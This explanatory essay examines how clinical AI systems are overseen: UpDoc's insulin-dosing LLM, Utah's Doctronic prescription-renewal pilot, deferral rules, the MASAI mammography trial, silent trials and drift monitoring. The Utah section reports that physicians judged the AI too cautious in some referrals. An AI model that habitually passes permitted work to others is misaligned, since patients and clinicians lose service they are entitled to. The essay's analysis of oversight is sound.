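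UpDoc's maker calls it the first FDA-cleared product of its kind to let patients talk to a large language model. The clearance appeared in December 2025, but the company did not announce it until June 2026, as HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports. The language model probably handles only the conversation, while a conventional algorithm calculates the dose, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, which interprets the public documents and a patent. The FDA's summary also requires software updates to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs must always give the same dose.

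Suppose a clinician sets a starting dose of 10 units and a maximum of 40. Every three days, the software averages the patient's last three morning readings and adds 2 units if the average is above 130 mg/dL. The dose can rise 15 times, so it takes at least 45 days to reach the maximum. If the patient's blood sugar is still too high then, the software can't raise the dose further and the clinician has to decide what to do. The clinician has made one plan instead of up to 15 dosing decisions.

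The limits don't protect the patient from every error. If the three readings are 125, 128 and 115, the average is about 123 and the dose should stay the same. But if the language model hears "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the average becomes about 134 and the algorithm, following its rule, raises the dose by 2 units. A glucose meter that sends readings directly to the app, which UpDoc also allows, would avoid this mistake.

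The FDA cleared UpDoc because it was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing product. The FDA summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable", and the company supplied software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use UpDoc safely. This evidence can show that UpDoc follows a clinician's plan, but it does not show whether clinicians choose good plans or whether patients do better with it than with ordinary care.

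The company can also change the highest dose that clinicians can configure, or how many readings go into an average, under a plan that the FDA approved in advance. These changes first require tests and a review by clinical experts. If the app averaged six readings instead of three, the misheard number in this example would raise the average by about 6 points instead of 12, which would not be enough to trigger a dose increase.

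### Utah's experiment with prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. State and federal law did not technically permit this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The patient first proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests, and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

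Experts set these limits partly through a list of permitted drugs. The version in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has 192 entries. Many are fairly safe, such as vitamins and allergy tablets, but the list also includes blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. Mistakenly renewing one of those could do serious harm, even if the renewal is considered routine.

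The agreement reduces physician review in three steps:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes out first and a physician reviews it afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

In the first phase of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, a physician is in the loop. In the second phase, a physician can correct a mistake only after the pharmacy has received the prescription, and in the third, most renewals get no physician review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a different account of the second phase, in which the company would check only 10% of cases.

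In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. These percentages correspond to the following counts per 1,000 requests.

| AI's recommendation | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Pass the case to a physician | 193 | 87 | 280 |

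In the 65 disagreements over renewals, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. In the other 87, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomed this caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and in 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two approved. But there is no report of a second review of the 655 renewals the first physician had approved, so adding a second physician could only raise the agreement rate. The 91% figure is fairer, though it also came from physicians who worked with Doctronic and had seen the AI's recommendation. The state has since started an independent review.

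The sample is also too small to rule out rare harm. If 1 renewal in 1,000 were seriously wrong, there would be a 78% chance of no such error among 250 patients with one renewal each, and a 29% chance of none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases. In the third phase, if the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and physicians sampled 5% of them, they would come across a serious error about once every 20 months.

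According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence that the system benefited patients.

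Utah's own medical experts were among the critics. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's suspension. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the prescriber has to check whether the drug still works and is safe. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) kept the pilot running but promised to involve the board more. The state later clarified who is liable and shortened the drug list. The list lost one drug according to slides from the State of Utah, and two according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

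In October, a physician still had to approve every Doctronic renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots with similar stages that Utah announced that month. Nolla Health's pilot lets AI write first prescriptions for acne, limited to eight creams and gels. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 within about a week, then at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee these reviews. HealthDay reports that each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. This could make that clinician a moral crumple zone.

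### When should a system ask for an expert?

The Utah system passes a case to a physician when it meets a trigger, such as conflicting information. Another approach is to estimate who would do better on each case. The rule, known as a deferral rule, is to send a case to the expert when:

expert's expected error on this case < machine's expected error on this case

The comparison has to be case by case, because a machine that is better on average may be worse for some kinds of patient. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 scans.

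| Type of scan | Scans | Machine's errors | Expert's errors | Better reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 7 | 14 | Machine |
| Dense tissue | 150 | 12 | 6 | Expert |
| Previous surgery | 50 | 6 | 2 | Expert |
| Blurred | 100 | 30 | 35 | Machine |
| Total | 1,000 | 55 | 57 | |

The machine alone makes 55 errors and the expert alone makes 57. If the expert reads only the 200 scans with dense tissue or previous surgery, the total falls to 45 (7 + 6 + 2 + 30).

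Sending the expert the scans the machine finds hardest, which here are the blurred ones and those of patients who have had surgery, would bring the total to 56 (7 + 12 + 2 + 35). That is slightly worse than using the machine alone, because the expert finds blurred scans even harder than the machine does. Since neither reads blurred scans well, the best response is probably to take another scan, as IDx-DR does with poor photographs.

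Experts also have limited time. Reading the 50 scans from patients who have had surgery prevents 4 errors, or one for every 12 or 13 scans. Reading the dense scans prevents one error for every 25. A hospital with time for only 50 extra readings should start with the surgery patients. If some errors are more dangerous than others, it should compare expected harm instead of counting errors.

The two estimates this rule needs are hard to get. The machine's confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy on patients unlike those in its training data. To estimate the expert's error, a hospital needs past readings with known outcomes for each type of case, and the result may not apply to the radiologist on duty. The expert may also perform differently once the machine is involved, because of fatigue, automation bias or having only the harder cases left to read.

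### A second reader for one mammogram in ten

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested a related idea on more than 105,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. For half of the women, software called Transpara first gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists as they read.

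The software decides only which examinations get a second reader. This isn't a pure deferral rule, because a radiologist reads every examination and the score measures suspicion of cancer rather than who is more likely to be wrong. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is about 1.1 readings per woman (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) instead of 2, a reduction of 45%, close to the 44.3% the trial measured.

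A second reader is much more likely to find cancer in examinations with high scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the software on past Norwegian mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If a tenth of all examinations get the top score, as in MASAI, these cancers are about 60 times as common in that group as in the rest (0.871 / 0.1 compared with 0.129 / 0.9).

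The researchers published results in stages.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women recalled for more tests, first 80,033 women | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False alarms, first 80,033 women | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, whole trial | 6.4 | 5.0 |

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the difference in cancers found at the first stage could still have been due to chance (P = 0.052). Over the whole trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers without significantly more false alarms. The trial didn't directly test the *JAMA* argument that a physician in the loop makes good AI worse, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. But it does show that one radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for most mammograms.

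Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The follow-up published in 2026 therefore looked at interval cancers, which appear between a clear screening result and the next screening. These are often cancers that the readers missed or that grew quickly. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the reduction was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI was not worse by more than a set margin. We can be fairly confident that using fewer readers did not cause more interval cancers, but not that AI prevented any.

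The follow-up also found that sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity can rise even if nobody benefits, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which appear between screenings. If both groups had 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women, sensitivity would still be 74% with standard reading (5.0 / 6.8) and 78% with AI (6.4 / 8.2).

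With the same assumed rate, a 12% reduction would mean about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, while AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening. So most of the extra cancers must be ones that would have appeared later, perhaps at the next screening, or would never have caused symptoms. The position paper argues that the benefit is genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but it will take longer to find out whether fewer women die.

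Programmes elsewhere have also found more cancers after introducing AI. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the improvement.

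In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if both radiologists had called it normal, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. This keeps the radiologists' judgement independent of the AI's, but it saves no reading time.

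### Better records, same outcomes

MASAI is unusual in measuring interval cancers, since many studies of clinical AI assess only whether the clinician's decision looked better. A trial in Kenyan primary care, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, measured both decisions and outcomes. Clinicians with AI advice recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans than those without it, but the advice did not reduce treatment failure.

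There are several possible explanations. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and others can't afford the drug or stop taking it. Clinicians may also have written better notes without treating patients very differently. The AI could correct a mistake in any of these cases and still leave the patient no better off.

The effect may also have been too small to detect. Suppose that treatment fails in 5% of patients, that clinical errors cause a fifth of those failures, and that AI prevents 15% of the errors. The failure rate would fall from 5% to 4.85%. Reliably detecting a change that small would require more than 300,000 patients in each group. So the result doesn't prove that the advice was useless, but a clinic can't treat better records as evidence that AI has improved its patients' health.

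### Running the system without using its answers

A hospital can test a system on its own patients before anyone relies on it. In a silent trial, the system receives live data and produces answers that clinicians don't see. Researchers later compare these answers with what the clinicians decided or, better, with what happened to the patients.

Such a trial can reveal faults that don't show up in old data. A laboratory result may reach the live record six hours later than the training data suggested, or the hospital may use a different code for a missing heart rate. The hospital can also find out how many alerts the system would produce. A tool that looked accurate in earlier tests may raise 90 alerts a day on a ward where nurses have time for 10.

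In the IDx-DR trial, the software sent its results to a research organisation, and clinic staff did not see them. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, by contrast, physicians reviewed recommendations that the AI had already made. If they had decided on each renewal before seeing the AI's recommendation, the 91% agreement rate would have been better evidence that the AI reasoned as they did.

Silent trials can't show how clinicians will react to the system, which the experiments on automation bias suggest is a large part of the risk. They also can't show what would happen if the system changed patients' treatment, so the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk would have passed a silent trial.

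The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do if the hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger. Warning the doctor could save the patient's life, but the trial would no longer be silent for that patient. One compromise is to have a clinician outside the ward check the most urgent alerts and intervene only when the patient's record supports them.

### Watching the system after launch

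Once a system is in use, someone has to watch for drift. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after deployment.

Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes when the software goes live, but the evidence is too weak to show this. A hospital may monitor its software without describing this in a paper. The sample is also very small. Even if the twelve studies were chosen at random, finding none with formal oversight would be compatible with up to about 22% of all deployments having it. The result does suggest that researchers pay much less attention to what clinicians do after launch than before it.

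IDx-DR shows why monitoring is hard. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that the system's autonomy saves time but removes the regular feedback that a clinician's corrections would provide.

Suppose a group of clinics screens 1,000 patients a month, 100 of whom have the disease. With the trial's sensitivity and specificity, the software flags about 171 patients and misses 13. If a faulty camera lowers the sensitivity to 70% without affecting the specificity, the software flags about 154 and misses 30. Missed cases more than double, but the number of flagged patients falls by only 17. The clinics could easily overlook that drop, since the number flagged would normally vary by about 12 from month to month.

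Examining a few cleared patients would not help much either. Among 100 of them, specialists would expect one or two missed cases before the fault and three or four after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 1,000, they would expect about 15 before and 35 after. A single clinic can't examine that many, but a manufacturer or health service could combine samples from hundreds of clinics.

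When Digital Diagnostics paired a new version of its software with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina, it funded a new study at eight primary-care sites. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the researchers registered their plans for the 2023 study in advance. A new study is slower than making a change under a plan like UpDoc's, but testing on patients is reasonable because a new camera changes the images the software analyzes.

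A software update can also change the work that experts do. In the Norwegian test, a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. Under MASAI's reading rule, about half as many of these cancers would go to a single reader. But the two versions gave the top score to almost the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%), so the update probably wouldn't send many more of the cancers that radiologists had missed to a second reader. A screening programme could check this before updating by running both versions on its own past mammograms.
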